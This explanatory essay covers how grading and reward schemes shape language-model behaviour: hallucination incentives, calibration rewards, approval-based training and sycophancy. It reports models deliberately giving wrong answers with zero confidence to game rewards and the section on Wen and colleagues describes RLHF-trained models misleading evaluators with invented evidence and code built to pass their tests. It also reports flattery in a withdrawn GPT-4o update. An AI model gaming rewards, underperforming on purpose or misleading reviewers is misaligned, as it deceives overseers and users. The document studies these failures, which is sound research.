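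Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else is a main reason why language models keep producing confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. An abstention always earns 0, and whatever the agent believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of earning 1, so abstaining is never the best response. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

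"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a language model, was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining, because a random date is right about once in 365 attempts. This grading also favours false detail, because "September 30" might earn the point while "sometime in autumn" can't, even if that is all the agent has reason to believe.

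Scoring only partly explains why models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen them can't tell them from plausible falsehoods. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could still teach the model to say that it doesn't know. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, therefore concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable. But admitting ignorance lowers test scores, so developers who want high scores have little reason to teach it.

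Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses on a ten-point scale. They are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so admitting ignorance could score lower than making something up. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of zero would have a calibration error of zero.

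The sample was small, and it left out tests in the same collections that do accept "I don't know", such as a test of social bias where that is often the right answer. Kalai and colleagues were interested in the benchmarks that get the most attention. They argue that if developers compete on those, another specialised hallucination test won't change much.

### Charging for errors

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. An agent with belief $p$ expects

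$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.) The auditor's first answer is then worth an expected 0.8 points and its second 0.6. The third, with a belief of 0.7, would lose an expected 0.2, so the auditor answers two questions, leaves four blank and expects 1.4 points. If it guessed at all six, it would expect to lose 4.2 points.

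The principal sets this cut-off and it stays fixed, unlike the cut-offs under precision and the F-score. To choose it, the principal can compare the harm a wrong answer does with the good a right one does. If replacing the wrong valve costs three times what replacing the right one saves, the penalty should be 3. Kalai and colleagues think tailoring the penalty like this is impractical for a public benchmark, since the harm varies with the user and the task. They suggest stating the threshold in each question's instructions instead, even if the number is arbitrary. Several large exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have announced penalties in this way.

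Stating the threshold lets a single model do well at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores better when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains scores better when it is low. If the model is told the threshold, the best policy is always to answer when its belief is above the threshold and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it without asking the model for probabilities, by raising the threshold and seeing whether accuracy rises too.

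By late 2026, benchmarks had changed only in part. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one and nothing for an abstention, which amounts to a confidence threshold of one half. Kalai and colleagues' argument had also appeared in *Nature*, retitled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. But *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes right-or-wrong grading as standard. In October, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a new training method on AA-Omniscience as well as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey. Penalties for errors seem to have arrived mostly through additional tests, which Kalai and colleagues expected to be insufficient.

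### From a threshold to a stated confidence

A single threshold reveals little about the agent's beliefs. At $t=0.75$, the principal learns that two of the auditor's beliefs are above the threshold and four are below it, but can't tell the belief of 0.7 from the belief of 0.1. The principal could repeat the test at many thresholds, but it is easier to ask the agent for its confidence $c$ that its answer is right, and treat $c$ as an instruction to answer at every threshold below $c$ and abstain at every threshold above it.

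Suppose the principal then averages the results over all thresholds, giving the threshold $t$ a weight of $w(t)$. A right answer earns 1 at each threshold below $c$, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ at each. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study this construction in general. With the weight $w(t)=2(1-t)$, the averages are

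$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{for a right answer,}$$
$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2 \quad\text{for a wrong one.}$$

This is the Brier score of the stated confidence, plus one point for a correct answer. The weights add up to 1, so the principal could also draw a single threshold at random after hearing $c$ and give the same score on average.

The construction also shows why honesty is best. An agent that overstates its confidence answers at thresholds between $p$ and $c$, where answering loses points on average. The weighted expected loss at each threshold $t$ in that range is $2(t-p)$, and these losses add up to $(c-p)^2$. An agent that understates its confidence abstains at thresholds where answering would gain points on average, and the gains it misses also add up to $(c-p)^2$, so this is the expected Brier penalty for a misreport in either direction.

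Weighting every threshold equally gives a score of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so the loss from a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1. Weights that favour low thresholds more than $2(1-t)$ does penalize overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues trained small language models with a range of weights. Those that penalized overstatement less generally produced more overconfident models than the others, while on one set of mathematics problems equal weights left the model well calibrated rather than underconfident. A principal more concerned about overconfidence than underconfidence can therefore choose weights that penalize overconfidence more, while keeping the score strictly proper.

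### Training a model to state its confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses the reward with weight $2(1-t)$ to train language models and calls the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence. Its expected reward for an answer with a chance $p$ of being right and a stated confidence $c$ is

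$$p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

Both parts of the paper's main theorem follow from this expression. For a given answer, the best confidence to state is the true chance that the answer is right. When the agent states its confidence honestly, the best answer is the one most likely to be right, because $p^2$ rises with $p$. The agent therefore has no reason to give up accuracy to improve its calibration.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require combining two passages. They gave the model eight passages per question, including both relevant ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest. The model therefore saw some questions it could answer from the passages, some it could partly answer and some for which it had only its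 memory. They trained a comparison model the same way but rewarded it only for correctness.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
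| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The comparison model got 37 per cent of its answers wrong, so its calibration error of 0.37 is what it would have had if it claimed complete certainty every time. Its reward did not depend on stated confidence, so training did not correct its overconfidence.

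Training a second large model to predict when the first one's answers are right achieves much of the same improvement. On HotpotQA, this classifier's calibration is nearly as good as RLCR's (third row), and RLCR's practical advantage there is that it needs only one model. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward alone.

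Results on unfamiliar tasks are weaker. The calibration error of 0.21 is less than half the comparison model's but seven times RLCR's own figure on HotpotQA. The model's confidence was also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 elsewhere, although the probabilities can't sum to more than 1 if only one answer can be right. A proper score rewards honest confidence only on the questions it scores, and a model can earn that reward by learning how reliable it is on one type of question.

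The researchers also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from having the model analyse its uncertainty. Most of it came from the reward. Telling the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model's answers raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the answers by more than half.

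### When a wrong answer pays better

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because an agent controls its answers as well as its confidence. Under the plain Brier score, an agent can give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. Adding a point for each correct answer prevents this with some proper scores, but not all.

Suppose the principal adds one point for a right answer to the logarithmic score, so that a right answer earns $1+\ln c$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-c)$. An agent makes an honest attempt at a question on which it has a 0.2 chance of being right, and states a confidence of 0.2. It expects

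$$0.2\,(1+\ln 0.2)+0.8\,\ln 0.8\approx-0.30.$$

An agent that writes nonsense and states a confidence near zero expects a score of almost 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The agent's stated confidence is honest, but the principal doesn't get a useful answer.

A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0 under all three rewards. From honest attempts at its six questions, the auditor would expect the following.

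| Belief | One point plus Brier | One point plus twice Brier | One point plus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |

With the logarithmic score, the auditor maximizes its expected score by deliberately getting its last three answers wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Doing this raises the expected score whenever the auditor's belief that its best answer is correct is below about 0.65. With a doubled Brier term the threshold is 0.5, so even a bounded score can reward deliberate errors if it is weighted too heavily relative to correctness.

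Tan and colleagues work out when a scheme is safe. Write $f(c)$ for the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. Their conditions are:

- $f'(c)/(c-1)$ and $g'(c)/c$ are equal at every confidence $c$ between 0 and 1.
- That common value is never positive.
- As $c$ approaches 0, $f(c)$ is at least as large as $g(c)$.

The first two conditions make honest confidence a best report, and the only best report if the common value is always negative. They also ensure that as confidence increases, the reward for a right answer, $f$, never falls and the reward for a wrong answer, $g$, never rises. The third condition prevents the hack. It needs checking only near zero confidence, because if a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one there, it also does so at every higher confidence.

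The third condition is easier to see on the curve $G(p)$, the expected score of an honest agent, whose slope is $f(p)-g(p)$. A proper score requires the curve to be convex. A safe scheme also requires that it never slope downwards, because on a downward slope an agent could gain by becoming less likely to be right. The plain Brier curve, $-p(1-p)$, falls until $p=0.5$. Adding a point for correctness adds $p$ to the curve, giving $p^2$, which never falls. The logarithmic curve is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite bonus can remove all of its downward slope. A principal can instead restrict the range of allowed confidences. For example, with the one-point bonus, dividing the logarithmic term by $\ln 202$ makes the scheme safe for confidences above 1/203.

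Every average over thresholds with non-negative weights passes the test, because at any threshold a right answer never loses points and a wrong one never gains them. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse: every scheme that passes is such an average, possibly with a fixed amount added for right answers and another, no larger, added for wrong ones. Threshold penalties and correctness-plus-confidence rewards therefore describe the same family of schemes.

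Their experiments show that the hack happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5, in a version with three billion parameters, under each reward and sorted the test questions by difficulty. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| One point plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
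| One point plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| One point plus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The unsafe rewards caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Doubling the Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of some runs, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under the plain Brier or logarithmic score, with no point for correctness, accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets.

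Doubling the Brier term produced the hack on DeepMath, where accuracy fell to almost nothing, but made almost no difference on BigMath, an easier set of mathematics problems. Partial hacking is probably the greater danger to a developer, because a model that gives up on difficult questions can still improve its overall accuracy during training.

A safe scheme can still produce poor results because training may not reach the best policy. Weighting every threshold equally gives no incentive to answer badly, but on DeepMath it produced accuracies of 33, 23 and 29 per cent on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 53, 39 and 42 per cent for the correctness reward.

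### Announcing the payoffs or training on them

A principal that can't retrain a model can still tell it the payoffs. Zong and colleagues tried this with factual questions. In the prompt, they offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", asked the model to state its confidence, and added five general principles about truthfulness and responsibility. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the model thinks its answer has more than a 0.7 probability of being right. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

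With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a test with many obscure facts, and got 53.3 per cent of its answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56.4 per cent and got 35.5 per cent of those wrong. It withheld 64 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong and 19 per cent of those that would have been right. Its abstentions were therefore fairly well targeted, but a calibrated agent that followed the payoffs would have got less than 30 per cent of its answers wrong.

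It is less clear whether announcing payoffs works better than simply collecting the model's answers with their stated confidences and discarding the least confident ones. At the same rate of answering, the simpler method left GPT-5 mini with fewer wrong answers (32.3 per cent) than the full prompt did. The full prompt led to slightly fewer wrong answers with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (32.2 against 33.0 per cent) and clearly fewer with Llama 3 8B (51.5 against 57.1 per cent). Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7 per cent in how well abstentions were targeted, but most of that comes from Llama.

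The models also didn't treat the payoffs as a score to maximise. Without the five principles, 41.8 per cent of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 barely changed that figure, to 42.5 per cent, although a score maximiser would then answer only when more than 99 per cent sure. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced it to 28.5 per cent. A score maximiser would then never answer, but the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. It seems to have responded to the payoffs as a general hint to be cautious, and most strongly to the reward for abstaining.

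Training can make a model respond to the threshold more systematically. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and trained the model with the matching penalty of $t/(1-t)$, but the trained model behaved almost identically at every threshold. The method's developers blamed noise from training on so many thresholds, and other researchers suggested that a single model couldn't learn them all.

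He and colleagues found a more basic cause. The training used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at $t=0.5$, and 1 and −9 at $t=0.9$. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after this normalization. The size of the penalty cancels out in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups had one or two. The penalty was correct in theory, but GRPO removed nearly all information about its size before updating the model.

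Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. That causes a new problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1 and a few prompts with high thresholds can then dominate the training. So RLEC multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, with $b$ rising from 0 to 1 over the course of training. The expected reward for an answer with a chance $q$ of being right becomes

$$(1-t)^{b-1}(q-t),$$

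which is still positive only when $q$ is above $t$. Multiplying the rewards changes how hard each prompt pushes on the model, and the best decision stays the same. By the end, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, so no penalty exceeds 1 point.

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 questions, half mathematical and half from HotpotQA. Raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the model's abstention rate from about 19 to 49 per cent and the accuracy of its answers from about 68 to 81 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. The same change had little effect on the models trained with a fixed penalty or with Explicit Risk Thresholding.

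The model's accuracy still falls short of the threshold. A model with accurate beliefs that answered only when more than 90 per cent sure would be right more than 90 per cent of the time, but this one was right 81 per cent of the time. A user who took "0.9" as the guaranteed accuracy would be misled. Still, the results show that a small model can learn to adjust its answers to a stated standard, which the earlier failure had left in doubt.

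The choice between RLCR and RLEC depends on who should set the confidence threshold, and when. RLCR's stated confidence suits a principal that passes the same answer to several people, since each can decide how much confidence to require. RLEC's explicit target suits a user who wants only an answer or an abstention, without having to interpret a probability. RLEC scored about as well as RLCR on calibration with the four-billion-parameter model and somewhat better with a larger one.

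### Confidence during a long task

If an agent reports its confidence while working on a task that takes hours, somebody can step in when its estimate of success drops sharply halfway through. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) extends proper scoring to a whole series of such reports.

At each step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, the agent reports $r_i$, the probability that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. When the task ends, the principal knows the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and calculates

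$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i\,S(r_i,Y),$$

where $S$ is any strictly proper score and the weights $a_i$ are positive numbers fixed in advance. Raghu and colleagues call this the Trajectory Proper Score. Each report appears in only one term, and the honest report maximises that term, so the sum is highest when every report is honest. The proof would fail if the agent could influence the weights.

Their usual weights decline because an early misjudgement can spoil everything that follows. Over four steps they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose an agent repairing a pump reports a 0.6 chance of success, drops to 0.3 after damaging a seal, recovers to 0.7 and then 0.9 once it has found a replacement, and succeeds. Its Brier scores for the four steps are −0.16, −0.49, −0.09 and −0.01, and the weighted sum is −0.23. Although the second step scored lowest, 0.3 was the best report available at that moment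 if pumps with damaged seals end up repaired 30 per cent of the time.

Common alternatives first reduce the series to one number, such as the last report or the average, and then score that. Applying a proper score to the average rewards an honest average, but gives a series of 0.2 and 0.8 the same score as 0.5 and 0.5. Trajectory calibration error groups the single numbers into bands and compares each band's average with its success rate. If half the tasks have a 0.82 chance of success and half have a 0.98 chance, an agent that reports 0.9 for all of them can get a calibration error of zero, even though its reports don't distinguish the two groups. Ranking measures check only whether successful tasks received higher numbers than failed ones, so they ignore the size of the probabilities. In tests on four sets of tasks, Raghu and colleagues found that rescaling an agent's probabilities could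 change the Trajectory Proper Score substantially while hardly changing the ranking measures.

Many long tasks stop before anyone knows how they would have ended, often because the agent runs out of steps. If the principal can estimate $q$, the chance that the task would have succeeded from that point, it can replace each missing score with the average

$$q\,S(r_i,1)+(1-q)\,S(r_i,0).$$

One way to estimate $q$ is to restart the task from the stopping point many times and count the successes, but this takes a lot of compute. A simpler approximation, which needs no extra runs, is to treat every unfinished task as a failure. The best report is then the probability of succeeding within the limit, not the probability of succeeding eventually. This may be the more useful number for a principal with a fixed budget, as long as the agent is told which one to report.

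Both versions assume that the decision to stop a task reveals nothing more about its likely outcome. This holds if tasks stop at a fixed limit on steps, but not if a monitor stops them because they look likely to fail. A principal that uses the reports to decide when to intervene is acting as such a monitor.

The Trajectory Proper Score evaluates an agent whose behaviour is already fixed. As a training reward, it would be open to the same hack as the plain Brier score: an agent that doubts it will succeed could fail the task on purpose, report a zero chance of success from then on, and get perfect scores for the remaining steps. If each step is scored with the Brier score and the weights add up to 1, adding one point for success removes this incentive. The total is then a weighted average of RLCR rewards, one for each step, and none of these rewards is higher for failure than for success,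 whatever the agent has reported.

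## Approval as the reward

Scoring confidence and abstention requires knowing which answers were right, and often nobody knows. A plant manager may never learn whether a pump the auditor flagged was really failing, so an engineer judges the finding instead. A company training a language model may have only a rater's opinion of each response. If the principal uses such a judgment in place of the outcome, a strictly proper score still rewards an honest forecast, but the forecast is of the reviewer's decision.

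### Forecasting the verdict

Suppose the reviewer rejects 30 per cent of true findings and accepts 5 per cent of false ones, whatever else is known about the case. An agent with belief $p$ then expects the reviewer to accept its finding with probability

$$q=0.7p+0.05(1-p)=0.05+0.65p.$$

Under a strictly proper score, the agent's best report is therefore $q$. With a belief of 0.5, its best report is 0.375, and an honest report of 0.5 scores worse by $0.125^2$, or about 0.016 Brier points. For its six suspected faults, the auditing agent does best to report 0.668, 0.635, 0.505, 0.375, 0.245 and 0.115. Even when it is certain that a fault is real, its best report is only 0.7.

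These reports are still useful because they rank the faults in the right order, and a principal who knows both error rates can recover the agent's beliefs from them. Recovering the beliefs is much harder when the error rates vary from case to case.

### When the reviewer already has an opinion

Suppose the reviewer can establish the truth in 65 per cent of cases. In the other 35 per cent she falls back on the opinion she held beforehand, and accepts the finding with probability $b$, her own estimate of the chance that the fault is real. The chance of acceptance is then

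$$q=0.65p+0.35b,$$

so the best report is a weighted average of the agent's belief and the reviewer's opinion. (With $b=1/7$, this reviewer makes exactly the errors in the first example.) The best reports for three different opinions are:

| Agent's belief | Reviewer thinks 0.1 | Reviewer thinks 0.5 | Reviewer thinks 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
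| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

A report of about 0.5 could come from an agent that believes 0.7 and faces a sceptical reviewer, or from one that believes 0.3 and faces a reviewer who is nearly convinced. The principal can't tell the two agents apart without knowing what the reviewer thought about that fault.

Yes-or-no answers make the effect cruder. If the agent earns a point whenever the reviewer agrees with it, it does best to give the answer she is more likely to agree with. For the third fault, a reviewer who starts at 0.1 will accept the finding with probability 0.49, so the agent earns more on average by reporting that the part is sound, even though it thinks the fault is 70 per cent likely.

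The score also changes what is worth finding out. Suppose an inspection of the pump would settle a question on which the agent's belief is 0.5. The inspection raises the agent's expected score by 0.25 points under a Brier score against the truth, but by only $0.65^2\times0.25$, or about 0.11, under a Brier score against this reviewer's judgement. Learning whether the reviewer's opinion is 0.1 or 0.9, if both are equally likely, adds nothing under the first score and about 0.02 points under the second. If she relied on her opinion in 70 per cent of cases, the inspection would add 0.02 points and learning her opinion would add 0.08, so the agent would gain more from studying the reviewer than from inspecting the pump.

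### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm relies on subjective evaluation, using the supervisor's judgement in place of an objective measure of performance.

The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the model simply. A supervisor needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can produce a good estimate by working hard, and the supervisor has a rougher one. If nobody will ever learn the right answer, the supervisor can only reward the worker for coming close to her estimate. This encourages work, because both estimates track the same quantity. But the worker may also pick up hints about what the supervisor thinks, and the same reward encourages him to use them.

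Suppose the worker's tests point to a pressure of 60, and he has heard that the supervisor favours 40. His best forecast of her figure lies between the two, so he reports that forecast. Even a diligent, confident and competent worker would do this. A flat wage would remove his reason to adjust the figure, but also his reason to run the tests.

Prendergast therefore finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort to keep its workers honest. Conformity causes inefficiency even when workers don't mind risk, and it is likely to make firms centralise decisions more.

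Researchers disagree about whether firms have to choose between effort and honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both. A single number has to convey both what the worker found and what he expects the supervisor to say. A firm could ask for the two separately and score only the forecast they jointly imply. The worker would then lose nothing by stating his finding honestly, although he might also lose nothing by misstating both numbers in ways that cancel out.

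Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, study employees who compete for promotion. Employees conform when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards, which corresponds to a heavy weight on $b$ in the formula above. The firm in their model may respond by making promotion more valuable, whereas Prendergast's model has weaker incentives, so there is no general rule in the theory for how strong rewards should be.

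*Why Yes Men* raises a good objection to the whole account. A supervisor in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the last moment, since a worker who knows it has no need to investigate. But real supervisors of yes men usually make their views plain. One suggested explanation is that a supervisor's own superiors judge her by whether her subordinates agree with her, so she gains from their agreement even when it carries no information.

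### Models trained to win approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the reward is a prediction of human approval. Unlike the auditor in the examples so far, a language model can influence the reviewer's judgement, because the reviewer reads its argument before deciding.

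*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind makes models more convincing without making them more correct. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

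For the reading task, they trained one model on a reward fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a general reward fitted to users' preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they first observed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so in training they rewarded a program with 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Evaluators then judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

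| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three models. (The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.) The models trained on reading learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests and avoided the common mistakes they looked for.

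In the first row, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6. Since correctness stayed nearly constant, evaluators must also have rejected more of the right answers. Training seems to have made them more likely both to approve wrong answers and to reject right ones.

Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators were often highly confident when they accepted wrong outputs. The evaluators' pay weakens this finding, because it was not a proper scoring rule. For each program, they earned 9 dollars if they claimed certainty and were right, 1 dollar if they claimed certainty and were wrong, and 2 dollars if they answered "unsure". An evaluator who had no idea whether a program was correct could therefore expect 5 dollars by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidences as probabilities.

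The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had limited time, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. But the cause, a reward that reproduces the reviewer's shortcuts, doesn't depend on model size.

### How training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a learned reward will make a model agree more often with a user's mistake. In the standard idealisation, training multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

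Agreement becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{\beta R}$ among the responses that the original model would give. Put more simply, agreeing responses have to be over-represented among the highly rewarded ones. If the model originally agrees with probability $a$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta R}$ for responses that agree and responses that correct the user, the change in the chance of agreement is

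$$\frac{a(1-a)(m_1-m_0)}{a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose a manager wrongly tells a model that a valve is sound, and the model originally agrees 30 per cent of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0 and $\beta=1$, agreement rises to 54 per cent. If the rewards are swapped, it falls to 14 per cent. High initial confidence in the correct answer gives some protection. If the model originally agreed only 1 per cent of the time, rewarding agreement would raise that to just 2.7 per cent, because the factor $a(1-a)$ is tiny.

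When $\beta$ is small, only the average rewards matter. A larger $\beta$, meaning stronger training, gives more weight to extreme rewards. Suppose a tenth of the agreeing responses earn 3 and the rest earn −1, while every correction earns 0. Agreement then has the lower average reward, −0.6, and training with $\beta=0.1$ makes it rarer. At $\beta=1$, the few agreeing responses that earn 3 outweigh the rest and agreement becomes more common, so a developer who checked only the average reward would have predicted the wrong direction.

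Any bias toward agreement in the reward comes from the people who compare responses. The usual reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the difference between two rewards equal to the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. If that model fits the labellers' choices, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of preferring it, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, are positive. Labellers can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons while correction gets the higher average reward. For example, if they prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs and correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement are about −0.09.

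Shapira and colleagues point out that this bias favours whatever the user thinks, so balancing the training data between two sides of a dispute won't remove it. Labellers may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

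Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the valve example, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of agreeing, so training neither raises nor lowers the original 30 per cent chance of agreement. Of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, this penalty changes the trained model least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is purely theoretical so far, although Papadatos and Freedman found in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several responses. The harder problem is that somebody has to detect agreement, which is often implicit, and know that the user is wrong. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

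Shapira and colleagues added a hint of the user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the average reward was higher for the responses that endorsed the mistake. They then had another model answer each prompt freely $N$ times and kept the response with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had received the higher average reward and fell on the others.

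The second test's result is partly true by construction, since the same reward sorted the prompts and picked the responses, but the gap measured on instructed responses carried over to ones that a different model gave freely. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is more informative because it means the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so training on approval doesn't make a model more sycophantic on every prompt. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the sizes of the gaps and on how undecided the model was. In the one full RLHF model checked, sycophancy was higher than before training.

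### The update OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI explained in a longer account that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought the combination might have made the model sycophantic. In statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

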